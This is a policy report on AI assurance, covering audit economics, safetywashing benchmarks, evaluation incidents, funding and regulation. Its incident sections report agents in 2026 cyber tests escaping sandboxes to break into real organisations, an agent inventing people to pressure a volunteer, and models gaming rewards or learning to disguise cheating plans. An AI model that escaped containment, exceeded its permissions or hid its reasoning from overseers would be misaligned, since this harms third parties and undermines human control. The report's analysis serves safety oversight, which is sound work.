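A safety technique that works on today's models can also create false confidence about later ones. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that such a technique may fail on more capable models, and that society may relax too early. They suggest it may even have been good that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot without safety training that was already available. The chatbot misbehaved blatantly but did little harm, and it alerted people to a problem that the training might only have hidden. This reasoning cannot justify leaving faults in a system that could do serious damage.

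The best protection is to state, next to each finding, what it does not cover, including later models. The operator should relax a safeguard only if the audit examined what that safeguard does.

### When a safer system becomes tempting to deploy

Some systems are so dangerous that even a selfish owner would not use them. If engineers make such a system somewhat safer, the owner may deploy it while it is still too dangerous for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this range of safety levels the "dangerous valley".

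The grid operator faces such a valley because it keeps all of the agent's $200 million annual benefit but can lose at most its $2 billion of assets, while a blackout costs the country $50 billion.

| Yearly chance of a blackout | Operator's average yearly result from deploying | Operator's choice | Country's average yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$200 million | Refuse | $0 |
| 5% | +$100 million | Deploy | −$2.3 billion |
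| 0.2% | +$196 million | Deploy | +$100 million |

Cutting the chance from 20% to 5% makes the agent four times safer but leaves the country $2.3 billion a year worse off. In this example the valley runs from 10% down to 0.4%. Guest and colleagues add that a developer that underestimates the risk may enter the valley by mistake, and that the same problem arises when a company decides whether to continue a dangerous training run.

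They support their argument with no measurements. Evidence from other fields about risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when better protected, is mixed. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, because their drivers drove less carefully. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws saved lives, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers put others in more danger. Flood defences may be a closer parallel to AI. The geographer Gilbert White observed in the 1940s that levees encourage people to build on the land behind them, so a flood that gets over the levee does more damage.

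A modest gain in safety can persuade someone to deploy an AI system and take on the whole of a risk they would otherwise have avoided, much as better flood defences can persuade people to build on a flood plain. The effect is smaller for a driver with better brakes, who may go a little faster and use up part of the gain in safety.

The answer is to make the owner's limit match society's. Guest and colleagues recommend licences that let a regulator block a deployment, and strong security so that a reckless group cannot steal a model and deploy it. If the law also made the operator insure the full $50 billion, and insurers charged a fair price, the operator would refuse any agent with a yearly risk above 0.4%.

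Guest and colleagues also consider what happens when the person in charge is malicious. They use "alignment" to mean that a system does what its developer intends. This helps a public chatbot refuse harmful requests from its users. But if a repressive government builds its own system, better alignment makes it more useful for surveillance and less likely to fail in ways that hurt the government. A regime that wanted to cut off power to protesters might prefer a reliable switching agent to human controllers, who could refuse.

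Assurance makes this worse if it gives such a regime confidence in the tool. The main remedies are to keep powerful models, and the computing power needed to train them, away from malicious groups. Guest and colleagues cite 2023 research in which removing most of a language model's safety features cost only hundreds of dollars once someone had its weights. For the grid, the agent's role description should name who may give it orders and require several people to approve any deliberate disconnection of a district.

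### Safety research that mainly makes models more capable

Work funded as safety research can speed up the development of more dangerous models. Training on human feedback made GPT-4 more helpful as well as better behaved. Guest and colleagues note that revenue from more useful models can pay for training the next ones. They doubt that accidental discoveries by safety researchers add much, because so many others are trying to make models more capable.

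A company can also present greater capability as greater safety, which critics call safetywashing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how easily common safety benchmarks allow this in *Safetywashing*. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into the single capability score that best explained the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100% means the rankings are identical and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

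| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY, used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resisting attempts by people to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
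| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, so a developer could improve those scores just by training a larger model. On the last two measures in the table, more capable models tended to do worse.

The choice of formula can decide the result. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of it on which lower is better, combines two things:

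Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% confidence scores 0.05. Lower scores are better, so the second model ranks higher even though its reported confidence never indicates that it might be wrong. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and calibration error alone.

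A test can still be useful when the correlation is high. The grid operator wants an agent that understands long instructions, and does not mind if that ability comes from a larger model. Companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, so the correlation cannot show what caused the scores to rise. It shows only that a better score is weak evidence of extra work on safety. Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory, which reasons from abstract arguments about AI, a "counterproductive paradigm". They accept that speculation can help people spot possible failures, and their correlations do not establish that alignment theory is counterproductive.

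Some of the same researchers later followed their own advice to design tests on which more capable models do not automatically score higher. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise holds to be true. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Ren and colleagues also want developers to publish each safety benchmark's correlation with capability. A buyer can also ask for scores from the same model with and without the new safeguard, which removes the effect of model size.

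### Tests that reached the outside world

To find out the most a model can do, testers often switch off the safeguards that apply to ordinary users and give it very hard tasks. In 2026 this practice led to break-ins at real organisations.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills, which was supposed to run without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August with a full technical report, describes how the set-up failed. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the models found previously unknown flaws in a shared service the sandbox relied on. The company had not switched on the monitoring it used for most internal coding agents. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

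The test also gave the agents no acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board were among those 198. Some agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they wrongly expected the scoring program to require more. The break-in did not improve their scores.

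OpenAI missed earlier chances to stop. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how serious this was. Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that the company missed or did not act on. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their report is therefore better evidence about the attack than about the missed warnings in the preceding weeks. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, isolated its sandboxes further, clarified who can stop a run, and begun rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken.

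Anthropic searched its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. Nobody had checked the connection beforehand or watched the tests closely. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply to him suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

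Anthropic's first account was too reassuring. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models treated the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that reading in a later assessment. When researchers replayed parts of one incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model, Mythos 5, still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now sees biased reasoning and recklessness in its models' behaviour. It had also missed a fourth incident, from January, and it acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe.

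The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed open internet access during a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise in late July with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten runs involved Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented people to press a volunteer into accepting harmful code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time, is introducing live monitoring, and checks that tasks can be solved.

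*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and then set rules for its partners. Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before each one. Prompts must state the limits as orders ("You should not access the internet"), not as descriptions that may turn out to be false. A monitor that knows the limits must be able to end the run.

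These changes have drawbacks, because a sealed test shows less about what a model could do on the open internet, and the model may recognise it more easily as a test. But the number of runs makes loose containment very risky. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 300,000 runs would produce about 13. Measuring rare failures takes huge numbers of trials, and each trial is another chance for a failure to do harm. Testers should therefore treat a dangerous test as a deployment, with its own safety case and at least as much monitoring as the finished product. For the grid agent, that means a simulator with no route to the live network.

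### When the measure becomes the target

A measure that people use as a target often stops being a good measure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. In 2015, US regulators reported that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had noticed the gap between test and road emissions by measuring the exhaust of moving cars.

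An AI developer can produce a similar result without meaning to cheat, because training rewards whatever raises the score. In February, Anthropic found that a model in training had learned to pile disclaimers and caveats onto its answers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. During a freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults, including ones that let a model collect rewards by cheating. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings.

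Anthropic then tested whether such cheating spreads to other behaviour by training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its sandbox, tamper with its own reward and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model misbehaved less, which suggests that the flawed environments caused much of the change. The result also supports Anthropic's own claim that its quality control prevented worse incidents, so an independent repeat would be valuable. If the result holds, a badly designed target can make a model more dangerous as well as making its score misleading.

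Regulators can make a similar mistake by accepting whatever is easy to check. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient" in which pressure to deploy quickly, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests favour checks of outward behaviour. Once lawmakers accept such a check in one law, they tend to copy it into later ones. Seth and Sankarapu present the gradient as a reason to expect the problem to persist, but not as a proven cause. One of their examples is the EU AI Act, which requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no standard for how accurate an explanation must be. A developer could arguably comply by providing an image that highlights the inputs that seemed to matter, even if it misrepresents how the system reached its decision.

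The most useful defence is to keep some tests out of the developer's hands and change them often. Anthropic used a test kept apart from training to check whether its newer models reasoned with less bias. An outside body would need to hold such tests if the result decides whether a company may deploy. The grid regulator should also measure harm directly where it can. If it counted only the commands that the interlock blocks, the vendor might train the agent to avoid those commands, and the agent could still do similar damage through the maintenance schedule.

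### Signs that an assurance programme is adding to risk

The grid operator can look for each of these problems in its own records.

| Problem | Sign on the grid | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | A safeguard becomes weaker after an audit that never examined it | Budgets, staffing and settings in the year after each pass |
| Risk compensation | The rate of dangerous commands falls, but the yearly total rises | Interlock records, alongside each extension of the agent's role |
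| Reliable tool in the wrong hands | The agent passes every test of obedience, but nobody has tested whose orders it accepts | The list of people and accounts that can instruct it |
| Capability presented as safety | Safety scores rise with each larger model, even without new safeguards | Scores for the same model with and without the safeguard |
| Harmful tests | The agent under test has more freedom or less monitoring than the one in service | Network connections and alarms in the test environment |
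| Measure turned into target | Published scores improve, but results on unannounced tests do not | Near misses, and tests that the vendor has never seen |

None of these signs is proof. A rising total of dangerous commands may be worth accepting, for example, if the agent also prevents many more power cuts. The operator has to compare the programme with what would have happened without it.

A programme that never fails an agent also deserves suspicion. If auditors wrongly fail 10% of sound agents, 30 sound agents in a row would all pass only about 4% of the time. Thirty straight passes therefore suggests that the auditors are more lenient than they claim, or that someone is discarding the failures.

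## Dividing effort between assurance and other safeguards

The grid operator cannot spend the same money on an audit, a better-trained agent and emergency generators. To compare them, it can break the chance of a catastrophe into three terms:

chance of catastrophe = share of systems that are dangerous × share of those that people deploy × chance that a deployed one causes a catastrophe

In the grid example, 10% of agents are dangerous, the audit misses 20% of those, and a dangerous agent in service has a 40% chance of blacking out the country within five years. Multiplying the three gives 0.8%. All the figures for the grid are illustrative.

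### Which work lowers which term

Safer training and buying a narrower system both lower the first term. *The Singapore Consensus* suggests research on systems that lack autonomy, breadth or high skill, because systems with all three are the hardest to control. The grid agent needs autonomy and skill at switching, but it doesn't need to write software or persuade people.

Assurance lowers the second term by keeping dangerous agents out of service. Containment and emergency preparation lower the third. On the grid, these safeguards include the interlock, trained controllers and hospital generators.

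Halving any one term halves the result, so the best purchase depends on what each improvement costs. Suppose $50 million would buy any one of these:

| Purchase | Effect | Chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Safer training | Dangerous agents fall from 10% to 8% | 0.64% |
| A better audit | Missed agents fall from 20% to 10% | 0.40% |
| Emergency preparation | Chance that a dangerous agent causes a blackout falls from 40% to 30% | 0.60% |

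The operator should buy the better audit first. The remaining faults will be harder to find, so another $50 million might cut the missed agents only from 10% to 9%. That would lower the chance of a blackout to 0.36%, whereas emergency preparation would lower it to 0.30%.

Emergency preparation also protects people from systems that nobody audits, such as stolen models. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd recommends several defences against engineered pandemics. Laboratories could sequence genetic material in wastewater and look for anything growing exponentially, while governments stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. These measures would help whichever model an attacker used, and even if AI was not involved.

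### When people overrule the audit

The second term depends on the audit's accuracy and on what operators do with its results. The audit catches 80% of dangerous agents. If operators deploy 30% of those anyway, that adds 24% of all dangerous agents to the 20% that the audit misses. The second term is then 44%, and the chance of a blackout rises from 0.8% to 1.76%.

Even with a perfect audit, the chance of a blackout would be 1.2% if operators still deployed 30% of the agents that failed. That is worse than the 0.8% they could achieve by obeying the imperfect audit. A regulator should therefore make the existing audit results binding before it pays for more accurate ones. It can cheaply measure how often operators deploy failed agents by comparing the list of failed agents with the list of agents in service.

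### Where the formula misleads

The three terms often depend on one another. Suppose that eight of every ten dangerous agents are clumsy and two conceal their faults. A clumsy agent has a 30% chance of causing a blackout and a concealing one has an 80% chance, so the average is still 40%. If the audit catches all the clumsy agents and misses all the concealing ones, it still misses 20% of dangerous agents. But every dangerous agent that enters service now has an 80% chance of causing a blackout, so the true risk is 1.6%, twice the 0.8% that the formula gives with the average. The third term has to describe the dangerous agents that pass the audit, which may be worse than the ones it catches.

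Work to reduce one term can also raise another. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a model that found ways to cheat on programming tasks and wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to disguise them. If such training halved the share of dangerous agents to 5% but doubled the share that the audit missed to 40%, the chance of a blackout would still be 0.8%.

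The formula also undervalues assurance because tests show people where other work is needed. Suppose the operator can afford either safer training or a new emergency plan. One would halve the risk of a blackout and the other would do nothing, but the operator does not know which. If it guesses, the chance of a blackout falls from 0.8% to an average of 0.6%. If a trial identifies the right choice first, the chance falls to 0.4%. If a blackout would cost $50 billion, the trial prevents an average of $100 million in damage by improving the operator's choice.

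Finally, the formula leaves out the benefits of a system, so refusing every agent looks like the perfect choice.

### Whether everyday assurance prepares for extreme failures

Most of the grid agent's failures would be small, such as leaving one street without power for ten minutes. Work on small failures is easy to justify because customers notice them. People disagree about whether this work also protects the country from a national blackout, or humanity from something worse.

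In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that everyday safety work builds the capacity to deal with extreme risks. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical safeguards. The review shows what researchers have worked on, but not whether that work would help in an extreme case.

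She supports this with the history of aircraft inspections, which were simple at first and became today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. She also expects visible benefits now to win support for longer-term research. Lawmakers can agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits even if they disagree about the probability of extinction.

Brundage makes a similar case for audits in *The Launch of AVERI*, arguing that companies should not check their own safety work, whether AI is a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one. He has a stake in the argument because he co-founded AVERI, a non-profit, to promote auditing.

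Much of what the grid operator builds for small faults would also help in a large emergency. After a year of investigating short power cuts, it would have good records, experienced investigators and a tested way to switch the agent off. Small and large failures can also have the same cause. An agent with no acceptable way to give up on a task may only waste time, or it may break into another company's computers, as happened at Hugging Face.

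The aviation precedent is weaker for existential risk, because aviation learned from crashes that society survived. Todd calls losing control of a sufficiently powerful autonomous AI "a mistake that can only be made once". Kasirzadeh accepts that AI presents fundamentally different challenges, but her reply that safety engineering has always advanced step by step does not answer this objection. Brundage compared outside scrutiny of various technologies over time and found that it usually either jumped after an accident that killed many people or grew slowly over decades. AI systems produced the scores for this comparison, and he warns readers not to take the details too seriously. If the pattern is right, though, people cannot count on scrutiny increasing soon enough to prepare them for a disaster that allows no second attempt.

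Concealment is the other difficulty, because a system that hides its aims may have an excellent everyday record.

How much protection carries over therefore depends on how much of the extreme risk comes from the same causes as everyday faults. Suppose the operator eliminates 90% of the causes of everyday faults. The risk of a national blackout falls by 81% if those causes account for nine tenths of it, but by only 9% if they account for a tenth. The operator's yearly fault statistics would look equally good in both cases.

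Researchers can test safety methods on some extreme failures before they occur. They build "model organisms", AI systems with a deliberately planted fault, such as the hidden objective in Anthropic's blind audit or harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. They then check whether their methods detect the fault, much as medical researchers test treatments on mice with an induced disease. *The Singapore Consensus* cites a survey that found too little work of this kind.

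It makes sense for companies to pay for everyday assurance, since they benefit directly from fewer failures. Governments and charities can then spend more of their money on work against concealed and irreversible failures, which customer complaints will not reveal in time.

### What researchers want to work on

More than 100 participants from 11 countries attended the conference behind *The Singapore Consensus* in April 2025. The agenda groups technical research into three areas:

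- **Risk assessment** includes better tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of AI's effects on society, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without stealing it.
- **Development** includes defining what a system should do, training it to behave that way, and verifying the result through attacks, mathematical proof and study of its internal workings.
- **Control** includes monitoring systems in use, off-switches, tracking the chips that run AI, and helping society withstand failures.

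Assurance spans the first two areas because the agenda counts verification as part of development. The boundaries between areas also depend on how the system is defined. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is part of development if the system includes the filter, and part of control if the system is only the language model. When funders compare totals for the three areas, the differences may therefore come from how the work was labelled.

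The agenda does not rank its priorities or propose budgets, but some of the priorities could reduce the effort that other safeguards require. According to the agenda, more precise measurement should reduce the need for large safety margins. If the grid agent's true failure rate could be ten times the estimate, the operator has to require an estimate no higher than a tenth of the limit. If a better test narrowed the possible error to a factor of two, the operator could accept an estimate of up to half the limit, which is five times higher.

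Brundage and colleagues propose a research programme to make the two strongest levels of audit feasible and affordable. One difficulty is knowing that the auditors have seen everything, because someone can disable a safety feature in moments or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Another is that companies often most want to protect the information auditors most need. Findings must also remain true after the auditors leave.

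One possible remedy is a data diode, a device that lets information leave a data centre but lets nothing in. It could report whether the computers are still running the audited model or have started training another, without letting an attacker send commands in. Another is proof of training, which accounts for how a company has used its chips and so limits the size of any model it could have built in secret. Brundage and colleagues also want researchers to develop "fingerprints" that reveal from the outside whether a model's weights have changed. The grid operator could use these to check that the vendor had not replaced the agent's model. There has been little research on whether they would also detect a change to the agent's instructions or filters.

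Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to try to fool all these devices, and they ask the leading companies to begin pilots now. Early pilots can use simpler methods, such as rewards for whistleblowers and careful vetting of auditors.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about checking whether countries follow shared rules. It describes six methods: security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The last three need relatively little preparation. Countries could probably evade the first three, which are technical, until research advances substantially. The paper suggests that government institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA could fund this research.

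### What funders pay for now

Nobody has a reliable total for spending on assurance research. The software engineer Stephen McAleese used grant databases to estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI, according to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, which carries a New York Times column. Because it relies on grants, his estimate probably misses most of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. It also covers all work on existential risk, not just assurance.

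Individual funding announcements give a rough sense of scale. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the commitments that one research non-profit obtained in 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million, set up in late 2023 by leading developers and philanthropists, which has paid for tests of whether AI agents can carry out harmful tasks. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. Some grants are never published, and the *ai safety funder bulletin* could not establish how much Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, spends on AI safety in total.

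The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* proposes common priorities for US federal agencies and a published annual survey of progress. If the survey also recorded spending, funders could see which subjects they were neglecting.

### How much Jones's model would justify

The economist Charles Jones, who earlier modeled how much extinction risk to accept in return for growth, has also estimated how much to spend on reducing that risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

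The right budget also depends on how well the spending works. If s is the share of GDP that society spends on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones sets η at 0.01, δ at 1% and V at 180, all of which he considers low. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

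His full model allows for diminishing returns. The main case assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction from AI after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the best yearly spending over the decade, or over the longer period where stated, and the risk that remains.

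| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

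Spending on safety work is highest when the work is moderately effective, because people are better off keeping their money if it hardly works and need less safety work if it works very well.

Sometimes the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is zero. In the main case, eliminating the removable risk is worth about 60% of a year's GDP. Jones multiplies this by 10, the number of years available, and by 0.5, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, which gives 3. Spending is worthwhile only if this product is above 1. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and society should spend nothing.

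Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and wide ranges for most of the other assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Giving some weight to future people raised the average to 18.4%, and allowing risks of up to 10% raised it to 20.7%.

The 8.1% average comes from simulations that each find the best choice for someone who knows the size of the risk and how well spending works. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either, so it should not adopt this average. Jones has no measurements of how effective the spending would be, so he assumes a range. In slides from August 2025, he settled on a lower figure, writing that it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or about $100 billion. He left open which measures would work best and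 asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund the research.

Even $100 billion is about a thousand times McAleese's estimate of worldwide spending. Safety organisations could not spend that much well at short notice. Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time on the measures he recommends. If there are 5,000 of them, $100 billion a year would be $20 million each. A government persuaded by Jones would have to begin with a much smaller sum, train more researchers, and increase the budget as trials showed which safeguards reduce the risk.

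## Choosing the rules: pledges, required audits, powers to block and halts

More funding for safeguards does not oblige companies to use them. Governments can accept companies' pledges, require disclosure and audits, give someone the power to block a model, make companies pay for harm, or halt development until someone shows that it is safe to continue. At the start of December 2026, the United States relied mainly on pledges and a few state laws, while the EU was still phasing in binding rules.

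### Who has to prove what

The choice of rule decides what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 100 national grids are each considering a different switching agent, and ten of the agents are dangerous. (The figures for the grid are illustrative throughout.) Each agent goes through two independent audits. Each audit catches 80% of dangerous agents and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. If the developer has to prove safety, an agent must pass both audits. If the government has to prove danger, it can block only an agent that fails both. As before, a sound agent is worth $1 billion over five years and a dangerous one loses $19 billion on average.

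| | Dangerous agents approved | Sound agents refused | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must prove safety | 0.4 | 17.1 | $65 billion |
| Government must prove danger | 3.6 | 0.9 | $21 billion |

The audits are equally accurate in both rows. If a blackout cost $5 billion instead of $50 billion, a dangerous agent would cause an average loss of only $1 billion, and the second rule would be better, at about $86 billion against $73 billion for the first. It therefore makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers where a failure would be catastrophic and on governments elsewhere.

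The five options differ in more than the burden of proof:

| Option | Who must prove what | Likelier mistake | Speed | Cost to smaller firms | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges | Companies choose what to show | False approval | Weeks | Almost none | Very little |
| Required disclosure and audits | The developer shows that it follows a safety plan, and sometimes that the plan is good enough | False approval, if nobody has to act on a bad audit | A year or more | Low if duties depend on size | Staff to license and inspect auditors |
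| Power to block | Usually, the government shows that a model is dangerous | False approval if the standard of proof is high, false refusal if officials need not give reasons | Days or weeks, once the law exists | Low until an order arrives | Experts who can judge a model quickly |
| Liability and insurance | The victim shows that the company caused the harm | False approval of risks larger than the company | Years | High if insurance is compulsory | Courts that understand the technology |
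| Halt | Developers show that it is safe to resume | False refusal | Years to negotiate | High for firms that train large models | Monitoring of AI chips worldwide |

### Voluntary pledges

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement of 29 September 2026, sets out four layers of control for companies. They should monitor what their models can do and stop them from hacking other systems, have an internal team check those controls, have an outside evaluator check them too, and put an independent board committee in charge. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

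The Accord creates no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

Pledges can take effect quickly. Within two months of signing, OpenAI had named its first four embedded assessors. Pledges also let companies try different methods while nobody yet knows what a good audit looks like. The Accord allows for its measures to become law later.

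Pledges are weak because a company can drop one when keeping it becomes expensive. A signatory that was losing ground to a rival could dismiss its evaluator without penalty. Presidents can change course just as easily. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day in office. Seventeen months later, in June 2026, he signed an order for a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The grid operator should treat a vendor's signature as a promise to produce evidence, and ask to see it.

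### Required disclosure and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require an outside audit. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

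In September, California added two laws about auditors, though it had not yet decided what audits to require of developers. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the governor also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to define an adequate audit.

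From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside the Californian and New York laws as a closely related statute.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can show that it complies. Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. The code calls for outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the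 company cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic given how few evaluators there are, but it also means that the shortage can excuse a company from outside evaluation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July, would place more duties on larger developers. Each size tier would keep the duties of the one below it.

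| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish a risk framework; have an outsider audit compliance with it every year |
| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

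The yearly audit checks whether a developer has kept the promises in its framework. A developer that promised very little could pass, though the bill would let officials set minimum requirements for the framework. The verifier instead has to decide whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For the grid agent, that test would allow one national blackout every 250 years, which is 40 times as often as the regulator's limit permits.

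Verifiers would have a strong reason to be careful, because the government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This exception rewards candour, but it may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, leaving readers unable to tell which ones matter. The penalty would also come too late to prevent a disaster if that disaster were the first clear sign of inadequate safeguards.

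The bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the disaster the grid agent is most likely to cause. Harm counts only if a model helps someone make a weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A national blackout caused by an agent that misjudged a storm would probably meet none of these conditions. The bill would preserve state rules on how people deploy and use AI, so energy regulators could still cover such accidents, but they would have to write the rules themselves.

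### What audit laws cost, and whom they miss

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and not start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Audits are affordable if only large developers need them. A verifier charging $20 million a year would add about 0.6% to the costs of a developer spending $10 billion over three years, but the same fee would take two-thirds of the budget of a developer spending $30 million a year.

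The drawback is that a small company may build a dangerous model. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous models. The bill requires officials to consider these advances when they review the thresholds, but it allows them only to raise the thresholds. Congress would have to pass another law to cover equally dangerous models that need less computing power.

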